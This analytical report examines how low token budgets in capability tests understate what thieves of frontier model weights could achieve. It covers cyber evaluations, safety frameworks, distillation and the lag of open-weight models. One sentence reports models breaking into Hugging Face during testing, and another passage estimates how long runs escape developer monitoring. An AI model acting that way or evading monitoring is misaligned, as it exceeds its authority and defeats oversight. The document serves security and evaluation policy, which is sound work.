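Time horizons are meant to be a more general measure than success rates, which depend heavily on how hard the chosen tasks are. AISI estimates how long each of its cyber tasks would take a human expert, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a horizon of 16 minutes when allowed 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI fixed that limit so that it could compare models over time, and says the limit understates what they can do. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models under this limit had doubled about every 4.7 months since late 2024.

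The later study recalculated the horizons at larger budgets. At the frontier, raising the limit twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, lifted the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. Another recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The sevenfold rise at the frontier is 2.8 doublings, equivalent to 13 months of progress in models at one doubling every 4.7 months.

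The 14-hour horizon is less certain than the 2-hour one. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, so the higher figure is an extrapolation. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few of those have a timed human attempt. AISI wrote in its earlier post that without the 2.5-million-token limit, success rates were too high to calculate horizons. The later estimates use a statistical method that still produces a number when success rates are that high, but the number can't be precise. The evidence that the horizon rises steeply with the token budget is much stronger than the evidence for its exact value at 50 million tokens.

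The token budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. For models released over the past year, AISI finds a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Newer models gain more from the extra tokens, so tests with a fixed limit understate ability more with each generation. For comparison, a horizon that doubles every 4.7 months would double about every three months if its trend were 60% steeper.

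#### Why longer tasks need more tokens

AISI also looked at the fewest tokens with which any model had solved each task. It combined 78 of its own cyber tasks with 211 of METR's software tasks, and found that the tokens needed rose with human working time as a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^a, with a between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times the tokens if the exponent a is 1, and five times as many if a is 0.7. The post also gives rough figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week, which grow faster than the fitted exponent allows. A 40-hour week is 2,400 times as long as a minute, so if a one-minute task takes 10,000 tokens, the formula gives at most 24 million for a week-long task. The exponent is the safer guide because it was fitted to measured tasks, though most of those tasks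 were shorter than a week.

A relation like this doesn't necessarily mean that extra thinking makes a model cleverer. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that bigger tasks take more tokens simply because there is more to do. A model can't write a large program in fewer tokens than the program contains. We should therefore expect token use to grow roughly in proportion to task size, even if extra compute made no task easier.

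The two effects differ greatly in cost. When success on a fixed task rises with the logarithm of tokens, each further gain multiplies the cost. The cost of a longer task that just needs more work grows roughly in proportion to the work, as it would with a human employee. A low token limit hides both effects, and the curve for a mixed set of tasks doesn't show which one produced the improvement.

AISI's figures suggest that tokens weren't the only constraint on long tasks. If they had been, the exponents above imply that twenty times the budget should have allowed tasks 20 to about 70 times as long, but the horizon rose only sevenfold. The comparison is rough, since the exponents are based on the cheapest success by any model, while the horizon measures 80% reliability by a particular model. But it fits the view that long tasks also require the ability to stay on course, which a larger budget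 doesn't guarantee.

### Runs of 100 million tokens and more

Some tests have used budgets well above 50 million tokens. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, its 32-step simulated network exercise. No model it tested completed the exercise with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model announced in April 2026, was the first to finish it. With up to 100 million tokens per attempt, Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

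Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to improve further with more. AISI then received a newer version of the same model, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second exercise, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. According to McFadyen and colleagues, the newer version plateaued on The Last Ones within the 100-million-token budget, as did Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model in the comparison. They think Sonnet 4.5 plateaued because it got stuck early, whereas the newer Mythos Preview had completed most of the steps and had little left to gain. A plateau at the top of a test doesn't show how the model would do with the same budget on a harder one.

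Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% (95% confidence interval). The exercises are also easier than attacking real networks, because nobody is defending them and there is no penalty for setting off alarms.

The largest token budgets have been used in tests on software tasks. *MirrorCode*, a paper from the research group Epoch AI, describes a benchmark developed with METR in which a model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. The model can run the original program, read its documentation and test its own version as it works. That version then has to pass tests the model hasn't seen, which on average make up about a third of all the tests. In the paper's main setup, each attempt could use up to 1 billion tokens, or more for the largest programs.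 The public leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days.

Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology program of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates the same job would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions failed one obscure test out of 2,001, so Epoch AI counts them as nearly perfect rather than strictly solved. One attempt at one of the largest programs ran for 19 days without human help and cost $2,600. Many software benchmarks cap spending at $1 to $10 per task, even for work that would take a person weeks.

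Large budgets weren't enough for every program. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) quotes the full results, in which 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run, another four had a run that passed over 99% of the tests, and the remaining four never reached that level. The leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could manage only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. As with Mythos Preview, a large budget helped only once the model was good enough to use it.

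MirrorCode is close to the best possible case for inference compute because the model can compare its output with the original program's any number of times, which gives it an almost perfect verifier. Epoch AI also can't rule out that models memorised some of the programs, since all are open source and probably appeared in the training data. But models rebuilt some programs that had passed a check for memorisation and failed to rebuild some that had not, so memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the results.

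### Weaker scaling in METR's tests

The best evidence against steep scaling comes from ordinary software tasks. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that the coding tools sold by Anthropic and OpenAI did not get more out of a model than METR's own simpler software. But for Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, performance hadn't clearly leveled off at the limit of 8 million tokens, so METR repeated the test with 32 million. The time horizon barely changed.

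If the software horizon had responded to tokens as AISI's frontier cyber horizon did, quadrupling the budget would have multiplied it by about 2.5, and METR would probably have noticed. But METR's result is preliminary and covers only one model, which is now old. It also starts from 8 million tokens, while AISI's comparison starts from 2.5 million, so the horizon METR measured at 8 million may already have included some of the gain. The result does show that a curve still rising at the token limit may have little further to rise. One possible cause, which METR mentions, is that an agent running short of tokens rushes to submit its answers, producing a late jump in success.

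*AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting less affordable*, another analysis of METR's data, finds that the leading models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of what a human would cost, and that this share hasn't grown as the horizon has lengthened. Capping spending on the AI barely slows the horizon's growth. A thief with a modest budget would therefore get most of the model's capability on tasks like these.

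More spending can also keep producing gains that are too small to matter much. In METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026), agents worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. They started from a record of about 86 seconds and could spend up to $10,000 over five days. The apparent improvements from the two oldest models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR timed the results again. Three newer models, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, kept improving their results roughly with the logarithm of spending into the thousands of dollars. But Opus 4.8's total improvement was about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5's was about 1%.

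METR estimates that people working on the contest need about $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement in speed. On that estimate, Opus 4.8 was better value than humans up to a budget of $3,300, and GPT-5.5 up to $2,300. These thresholds depend heavily on the labour estimate. If a 1% improvement costs a person only $1,000, the threshold for Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the threshold rises to $14,400. The agents' improvement in speed was small, and its size doesn't depend on the labour estimate.

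Between 70% and 90% of the money in these runs paid for experiments on AI chips rather than for inference, and the agents probably used the chips wastefully. A thief who wanted a model for AI research would also have to pay for experiments, however cheap the tokens were. Cheaper experiments would let the agents reach the same speeds for less money, but METR doubts that they would raise the agents' best speed.

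*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also finds plateaus in broader data, with performance leveling off beyond some number of tokens for models from every release period it examines. But a holder of the weights with money left to spend can sometimes get past the plateau of a single attempt. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* observes that performance within one attempt typically flattens even on a logarithmic scale of time, while a larger number of shorter, independent attempts can keep adding successes if the holder has a good verifier.

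The steepest of these curves come from cyber tasks, mathematics and programs with thorough tests, all of which let an agent check its own work. Self-checking doesn't explain the difference between the cyber and software results, because most software can be tested too. AISI's longer tasks may need more exploration before anything works, while models at METR's limit may fail for reasons that more time doesn't fix. Nobody has yet tested this by running the same recent models on both suites across the same wide range of budgets.

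Newer models have since overtaken all the models these curves describe. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the NanoGPT study left out Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, and that Anthropic says Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends and checks its own work more reliably. Both improvements make long runs more productive. In AISI's tests and on NanoGPT, newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones did, so these slopes are more likely to be too low than too high for current models, at least on tasks those models can't already solve with a small token budget.

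## Why a developer's settings and test scores can understate what a thief gets

If a model does better with more tokens, a published score gives its success rate only at the token budget the developer happened to choose. A thief may choose another. For one model and one set of tasks, let C(b) be the success rate when the model may use b tokens on each task, counting every attempt at it. If D is the budget behind the developer's figure and T is the thief's budget, then

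hidden gap = C(T) − C(D)

The product in the earlier example is capped at 100,000 tokens. If the model succeeds 10% of the time under that cap and 50% of the time with ten million tokens, the hidden gap is 40 percentage points for a thief who can pay for ten million.

Many of the measured curves rise roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used. Where success rises by s points per tenfold increase, a developer's test with D tokens understates the success of a thief who uses T tokens by s × log₁₀(T/D) points. The gap therefore depends only on the ratio of the two budgets. A thief with ten times the developer's budget gains s points whether the developer stopped at 100,000 tokens or at 100 million, although the thief's bill is a thousand times as high in the second case.

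This definition assumes that the thief runs the model as well as the developer does. But results also depend on elicitation, which means using techniques such as better prompts, tools and scaffolding to get the most out of a model. According to the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, such techniques can improve performance by as much as multiplying training compute by five to twenty would. Malicious actors differ widely in their skill at elicitation and in the compute they can devote to it.

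### Three figures for one model

When people compare a stolen model with "the developer's version", they could mean the default product, which most customers use, or the most expensive tier, which offers the highest reasoning effort and the longest answers a customer can buy. They could also mean the model as the developer runs it in tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Those tests may use software and settings that no customer has.

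The table gives invented budgets for all three. The model succeeds on 30% of tasks at 100,000 tokens and gains 15 percentage points with each tenfold increase in tokens.

| Developer's figure | Tokens per task | Success rate | Gap for a thief with 100 million tokens | Gap for a thief with 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default product | 100,000 | 30% | +45 points | +15 points |
| Most expensive tier | 1 million | 45% | +30 points | 0 |
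| Dangerous-capability tests | 10 million | 60% | +15 points | −15 points |

Both thieves get more from the model than an ordinary customer does, but the richer thief can do more than the tests indicate and the poorer one can do less.

For security, the comparison with the tests matters most, because developers use test results to decide how well to protect the weights. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for instance, requires matching security controls for a model that reaches the "High" threshold in biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. If the tests use too little inference compute, the model may seem to fall short of the threshold, and its weights may get weaker protection than they need.

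### What keeps the budgets down

The default product has a small compute budget per request because the developer has to serve many customers. If it uses 10,000 tokens on each of a million daily requests, the same total would cover only a thousand requests at ten million tokens each. A low default also suits most customers, who wouldn't wait hours for an answer or pay a thousand times the price. Length caps stop a single answer from running on, and rate limits stop one customer from crowding out the rest. A thief with one important task and no customers has none of these reasons to limit the compute used on it.

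The most expensive tier has looser limits, but it still has a price, a maximum length and a quota. Its safeguards may also block the requests a thief cares about. A developer's published tests don't always cover this tier. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4, which describes the model's tests and risks, covered the Thinking version but not the Pro version.

Cost explains only part of why test budgets are low. AISI's cyber runs of up to 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so ten attempts at each of a hundred tasks would cost $10,000. That is very little for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training. Cost matters more for much longer runs. Epoch AI's 19-day software run cost $2,600. At that price, a thousand attempts would cost $2.6 million, and the developer might have to repeat them for later versions of the model.

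Testers also keep token budgets low on purpose, as AISI did with the 2.5-million-token limit on its time-horizon tests. A fixed limit is useful for following a trend, but the results are a poor guide to what a new model could do for someone with a lot of compute.

Test scores based on a single attempt at each task further understate what a thief gets. A thief can make many attempts, and only one needs to succeed on tasks where a computer can check the result, such as writing software exploits.

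### When the gap is positive, zero or negative

If a model's score is still rising with inference compute at the developer's cap, that score is a lower bound on what an equally skilled thief with a larger budget could get. In AISI's cyber results, the clearest example, anyone who knew only the 2-hour time horizon at 2.5 million tokens would have badly underestimated what a thief willing to spend $10 per attempt could get. The size of the gap is also unknown, because the score might level off just past the cap or keep rising until compute is a hundred times higher.

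If scores stop rising well below the token cap, the cap does not make the test understate what a thief could get. Scores on HealthBench levelled off early, so a thief with hundreds of times the usual token budget would do no better there. This conclusion applies only to the tasks and method tested.

A test score can also overstate what a thief gets, because the thief may have less money for compute than the testers. Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step network exercise in 30% of attempts, using up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and no model had completed it with less than 30 million. A thief who could afford only 20 million would probably have failed, so the hidden gap would be about −30 points.

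Negative gaps should be rare when a test run costs $10, because almost anyone able to run a stolen frontier model could afford some runs at that price. They become more likely as developers move to runs that cost thousands of dollars or report the best of many attempts, and when a thief has to split a budget across thousands of tasks.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has the most detailed rules on this subject. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues chaired the groups that drew up the Code, which was finalized in July 2025. Companies that sign it can use it to show how they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable general-purpose models.

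In one of the chapter's opening principles, signatories recognise that their risk assessments should include, "as reasonably foreseeable", the software around a model and "the computing resources available at inference time". The stated reason is that these resources matter to the model's effects, for example by changing how well safeguards work. The principle doesn't specify whether these are the resources a developer offers its customers or the ones a thief would use. It is also one of the recitals, which explain the commitments but don't set out steps for a developer to take.

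Appendix 3.2, on elicitation, is more demanding. Signatories must minimise the risk of under-elicitation, and the suggested means include adapting test-time compute and rate limits. They must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". Since test-time compute is the first means listed, it seems natural to count an actor's compute among its elicitation capabilities. On that reading, a developer whose scenarios include a state running stolen weights has to test with roughly that state's compute budget. But developers write their own scenarios, and a developer whose scenarios all involve customers misusing the product only has to test with as much compute as a customer could buy.

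The Code also entitles testing teams to the versions of the model with the fewest safeguards, and to "adequate compute budgets" for long runs, parallel attempts and repeats. It doesn't specify a number of tokens, but it does specify at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A run as long as Epoch AI's 19-day one would fit into those four weeks only once, leaving little time to fix a fault and start again.

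Between full assessments, signatories run lighter tests at trigger points, and inference compute is one of the suggested triggers. A developer that raised its product's reasoning effort might then have to test the model again. But the developer can't see when a thief decides to use more compute, so it has to test for that possibility in advance.

Some of the Code's exemptions could also depend on the test budget. The commitment to secure models against theft doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can download (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*, an unofficial online edition). Suppose a private model scores 40% at 100,000 tokens and 70% at ten million, while the best downloadable model scores 45% and 55%. The private model is inferior at the smaller budget and superior at the larger one, and the wording of the exemption doesn't make clear which comparison counts.

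Samwald and colleagues also let a developer skip independent outside testing for a model that counts as similarly safe to an earlier one. To qualify, the newer model must score no higher on lightweight benchmarks, and the developer must have no other reason to expect materially more risk. If the newer model gains more from long runs, as newer models have tended to, short benchmark runs could miss the difference.

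### What the companies' own frameworks commit them to

Twelve AI developers had published safety policies for their most capable models by late 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. These policies set out which capabilities would be dangerous and how the developer will respond when a model has them. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all take account of what adversaries could do, but none sets a token budget in its description of tests.

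OpenAI is the most explicit about whose abilities its tests should reflect. It says they should approximate what "the adversary contemplated by our threat model could extract" from a model it plans to deploy, so it uses the "highest-capability tier of system settings", the best available scaffolding and a version of the model that almost never refuses. This is a much better basis for estimating what a thief could get than the default product, but the highest tier is still one of the developer's own settings, and a thief has no reason to stop there. OpenAI also says that testing should depend on the access it expects adversaries to have, and gives the example of fine-tuning a model whose weights it intends to release. A thief with stolen weights would have much the same access, but OpenAI doesn't mention that case there.

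The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the 2025 version of the framework doesn't describe the capability tests in detail. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, so the next version might include those details.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) addresses theft more directly, defining misuse to cover "deployed or exfiltrated models". Google's testers seek to apply "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" so that they assess the systems people are likely to build with the model. What is appropriate depends on the threat scenario, so a rich thief should call for a large testing budget, but Google gives no figure for the thief's wealth or the budget.

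Google DeepMind also says its evaluations have to be conservative because other actors may put far more effort into eliciting capabilities than it puts into assessing risk. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than Google does. That assumption seems reasonable for most thieves, who have far less compute than Google. It is less safe for smaller developers, because a thief could have more resources than they do.

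According to the version history in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's original testing method included using 1% of compute for elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced these figures with more general requirements, including one to match the efforts it expected of potential adversaries, because specific methods can become outdated as research moves on. The 1% probably referred to training compute. If so, the old rule based the amount of testing on the size of the model, regardless of an attacker's resources. The replacement was a better principle but much harder for an outsider to check.

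The current version of Anthropic's policy, in force since July 2026, mentions neither a test budget nor inference compute. Anthropic now presents its evidence on capabilities in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. The policy does describe the resources of one adversary, a well-resourced team trying to develop novel chemical or biological weapons, such as a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong case that neither their products nor stolen weights would make a catastrophe from such weapons significantly more likely, which would probably require security close to SL4.

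If the team spent $1 million at AISI's average of $10 per run, it could pay for 100,000 runs of up to 50 million tokens each. Its runs might cost more, but even 10,000 runs would be far more than in any published test described so far. However, Anthropic mentions the team to define a dangerous capability, and doesn't say that its own testers should have the same resources.

Another of Anthropic's thresholds, for automated AI research, includes a cost limit. It is met if the company's models could replace its entire research staff at competitive costs, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. A model that could do the work at twenty times the cost would fail this test, though a rich state might be willing to pay that much. Anthropic would also consider the threshold met, regardless of cost, if AI dramatically accelerated progress in the field.

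### What developers report and how much margin they leave

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Code of Practice Safety and Security* compared what eight developers had published about elicitation for one model each. Anthropic reported flexible token limits in its cyber tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and results from five attempts on long virology questions. OpenAI gave GPT-5 twelve attempts at cyber challenges. Google gave Gemini 2.5 Pro between 10 and 50 attempts in its cyber tests, and its AI research tests used either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours. Both options total about 32 hours, so they seem to compare two ways of dividing the same budget rather than budgets of different sizes.

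The Future of Life Institute found no mention of elicitation methods for the other five models (Llama 4, Grok 4, DeepSeek R1, GLM-4.6 and Qwen3-Max). Their developers may have used such methods without reporting them. The weights of Llama 4, R1 and GLM-4.6 are public, so theft matters only for Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max.

These details are more than many developers provide, but they aren't enough to calculate how far the scores understate what a thief could get. Twelve attempts could use a million tokens or a billion, depending on the length of each. A reader would need to know the tokens allowed per attempt, the number of attempts and whether the success rate was still rising at the limit. Even fifty attempts can miss a rare success that a thief would probably find in hundreds.

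Developers can fairly answer part of this criticism. They test versions of their models that rarely refuse, so their scores already allow for a thief who removes the safeguards. For example, OpenAI disclosed that its models that broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during testing in 2026 were running with reduced cyber refusals. A developer's staff also know the model better than a thief would, and the largest developers have more compute than almost anyone who might steal from them.

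Some developers also allow for error in their test scores. OpenAI treats any one-time measurement as a lower bound on what a model can do. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its obligations under EU and California rules, says OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. Google sets "alert thresholds" designed to warn it if a model might reach a dangerous level before its next full assessment.

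OpenAI showed this kind of caution with its Astra model. In August 2026 it concluded that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused two weeks of training and kept many research workloads on hold until they could meet a tougher security standard. On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level. Had OpenAI waited for those results to tighten security, Astra's weights would have stayed under the old standard for several more weeks.

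A safety margin makes up for a low test budget only if it is at least as large as the hidden gap. Where success rises by s points per tenfold increase in tokens, a margin of m points covers thieves with budgets up to

10^(m/s) × the test budget

With a slope of 5 points per tenfold increase in budget, a 10-point margin covers up to a hundred times the test budget. With a slope of 18, as in AISI's illustration of a cyber task, the same margin covers less than four times the test budget. Newer models could use up to 50 times the tokens of typical cyber tests, and a developer would need a margin of about 31 points to cover that difference at a slope of 18. The developer could use a smaller margin if it tested at larger budgets, but it has to measure the slope to know how much smaller.

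## What stolen weights add over paid access and open models

The hidden gap measures how much more a thief could get from a model than its test scores suggest. It can't show whether the theft was worthwhile, because the thief could have spent the same money on a model that anyone can buy or download. Let S(m) be the success rate with the stolen model when the thief spends m on each task, and let W(m) be the best success rate that m would buy without theft. Then

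added value of theft = S(m) − W(m)

Here m covers only the cost of running models, so the added value must also repay the cost of the theft. The comparison is in money rather than tokens because a token costs more on some models than on others.

Suppose the stolen model succeeds on 40% of tasks at $10 per task, the best alternative succeeds on 30%, and both gain 15 percentage points with each tenfold increase in spending. At $1,000 per task, they reach 70% and 60%. A developer that tested its model only at $10 would underestimate its success rate at $1,000 by 30 points, yet theft adds 10 points at either budget. Theft is more attractive to a thief with a larger budget only if the stolen model gains more from extra spending than the best alternative does.

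### Paying for the same model

If the developer has already released the model, the closest substitute for a stolen copy is paid access to the developer's own service, where customers can also buy long runs and repeated attempts. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the cost of a 100-million-token run on Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at roughly $85 at advertised prices, so a hundred runs would cost about $8,500.

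Someone who steals a model's weights instead of paying for access avoids the developer's profit margin and the share of the price that pays for training. Ord argues that this saving matters less as inference grows. If a model costs $500 million to train and $50 million a year to run, a thief avoids about 90% of the first year's total cost. If the running cost rises a hundredfold, to $5 billion a year, the thief avoids only 9%. The thief may also pay more per token than the developer does. Banerjee expects that if a thief sold access to an unreleased model, the developer would release its own best model and outcompete the thief on price. Stolen weights may therefore add nothing for work that the developer is willing to sell.

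Stolen weights add much more for work that the developer refuses to do. In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested several models on cyberattacks. They switched off the closed US models' system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions. The results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) are therefore closer to what a thief would get than to what a customer would. If the public safeguards work, W(m) for paid access stays near zero on such tasks, however much the customer spends.

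A thief running a private copy of a model avoids the developer's monitoring, and this advantage probably grows with the inference budget. A developer can watch a customer's requests and ban the account, and a longer run gives it more chances to notice misuse. If it had a 1% chance of spotting misuse in each million tokens, a run of 10 million tokens would finish unnoticed 90% of the time, a run of 100 million 37% of the time, and a run of a billion almost never.

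Nobody can buy access to an unreleased model, so its W(m) depends entirely on older or weaker models.

### Training a rival on the model's answers

A rival can also copy part of a model's ability without access to its weights. In distillation, a company sends many prompts to a stronger model, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The new model runs on the company's own hardware, beyond the original developer's control. Distillation is a standard and often legitimate technique, but three US agencies warned about it in September 2026.

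NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of making distillation the core of their development strategy, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies say that since at least late 2024 the companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through millions of requests, and that this significantly shortened their development times and lowered their training costs. The companies bought access through grey-market intermediaries to get around regional restrictions and safeguards. So a developer's limits on paid access may hold back a determined, well-funded buyer less than they seem to.

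Tokens in these quantities are fairly cheap. Ten billion would cost $50,000 at RAND's 2024 price, though the rival must still pay to train its model. The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it omits the true cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek's spending on the tokens would barely change that total, so the agencies may mean the cost of producing such data independently.

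The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models it says DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. This inconsistency doesn't undermine the general accusation, but it is a reason for caution about which model contributed what.

A distilled model is an incomplete copy. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said in April that the campaigns let foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost. Moonshot's Kimi K3, which the agencies say was trained on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, suggests that the match may be only partial. K3 is strong on general benchmarks, but when UK AISI and CAISI had it write exploits for 41 known flaws in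 the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, it never reached the most severe level, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The leading US models reached that level on an average of 20 flaws.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests an explanation. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for attack code, so Claude's answers would contain few examples for K3 to learn from. Stolen weights would include the ability to write such code, even if the developer never let customers use it. If this is right, theft has the largest advantage over distillation on the tasks that a developer works hardest to block.

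The explanation is plausible but unproven. Open-weight models are also about 7 months behind on a furniture-assembly test of visual reasoning, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, even though developers have no reason to block questions about assembling furniture. Some abilities may just be harder to copy from written answers, or may depend more on model size.

The agencies advise developers to watch for unusual patterns of use, share information about them, and "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful as training data. Altering responses could make theft more appealing, because a company that distils a model can't be sure the answers it buys are the model's best, and running a stolen copy would remove that doubt.

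### How far open-weight models trail

K3's developer has published the model's weights, as have the developers of many strong Chinese models. Most potential thieves can therefore download a fairly good model for free, so what theft adds depends on how far the best open model lags behind the stolen one.

The most recent general estimate puts open models about three months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the date when a public closed model first matched each open model's score on a broad index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when its weights were released on 4 November. The lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model, so a thief would gain a longer lead at some times than at others. The best US open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind, but a thief has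 little reason to use only US models.

Other general estimates are a little longer. Epoch AI found that open models lagged by an average of four months in the first months of 2026, up from its estimate of three months in October 2025. It measured a gap in ability similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds a lag of 4.4 months in the length of task that models can complete. By its figures, both open and closed models can handle tasks of under eight hours, and closed models are ahead on tasks of 8 to 12 hours. CAISI's estimate is the longest, at about eight months behind the frontier in spring 2026, but it is for a single model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is not always the best open one.

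The lag seems to be longer for cyber tasks. AISI's July study puts it at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the leading open model, GLM-5.3, scored as well as closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. The estimates are close enough that half a year is a reasonable working figure.

These lags limit how long a theft stays valuable. If a thief steals a model on its release day and open models are three months behind, a free download should do about as well three months later. A thief who steals the same model three months before its release gets a six-month lead over open models, and nobody can buy access to the model for the first three months. Raschka notes that developers may have reached a given score earlier with private models, so the published lags may understate the lead of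 an unreleased model.

The same delay also helps defenders. AISI describes it as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers have similar abilities without safeguards. A theft can remove that time, at least against the attacker who holds the weights.

### Comparing them at the same cost

A lag in months doesn't account for the cost of obtaining the scores being compared. At the prices AISI lists, $85 pays for one 100-million-token run on Opus 4.6, nearly two on GLM-5.2 (about $46 each) or about 71 on DeepSeek V4 Pro ($1.19 each).

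AISI also compared costs on cyber tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A thief wouldn't pay Anthropic's prices, but would have to run stolen Opus 4.6 for less than half its price to match GLM-5.2, and stolen Opus 4.5 for about 1/45 of its price to match DeepSeek. On tasks like these, the added value of theft is probably negative.

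The comparison is less clear on harder tasks. K3 completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, in one of ten attempts within 100 million tokens. The two best closed models succeeded in six and seven of ten. If K3 has a 10% chance per attempt and the attempts are independent, it would succeed at least once in nine attempts 61% of the time, and in eleven attempts 69% of the time. An attacker would therefore need about ten attempts with K3 to match the chance of success from one attempt with a stolen model. If each K3 attempt cost a tenth as much, theft would add nothing at equal spending.

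One success in ten attempts is weak evidence, however, and is compatible with a true rate from 0.3% to 45%. The simulated network also has no defenders. On a real network, each failed attempt would give the target a chance to notice, so a model that succeeds on the first attempt is worth more than this calculation implies.

Extra attempts may not help at all with the most severe class of browser exploit. K3 scored 0 out of 41, which is compatible with an average success rate of up to about 7%, but K3 may also be unable to produce these exploits at all. If it can't, theft adds the stolen model's entire success rate at any budget.

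### The exchange rate between training and inference

A weaker model might also catch up by using more inference compute on each attempt. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI studied this tradeoff in *Trading off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023), before reasoning models existed. According to MIRI's summary, they estimated that a developer could save about one order of magnitude of training compute by using one to two orders of magnitude more inference compute. Ord says ten times the inference compute is worth 3 to 10 times the training compute. Both note that the tradeoff has limits, and Ord says gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude.

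In August 2026, Fernando Ruiloba Portilla published newer figures in his analysis for MIRI. He grouped models by estimated training compute, averaged the ten best scores at each level of token use, and looked at how many tokens each group needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens, and those trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. These appear to be totals for the whole benchmark, so only their ratio matters.

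Ruiloba Portilla concludes that saving one order of magnitude of training compute costs about 1.4 orders of inference compute. His own token counts give a lower figure:

1,600,000 / 111,300 ≈ 14, and log₁₀(14) ≈ 1.2

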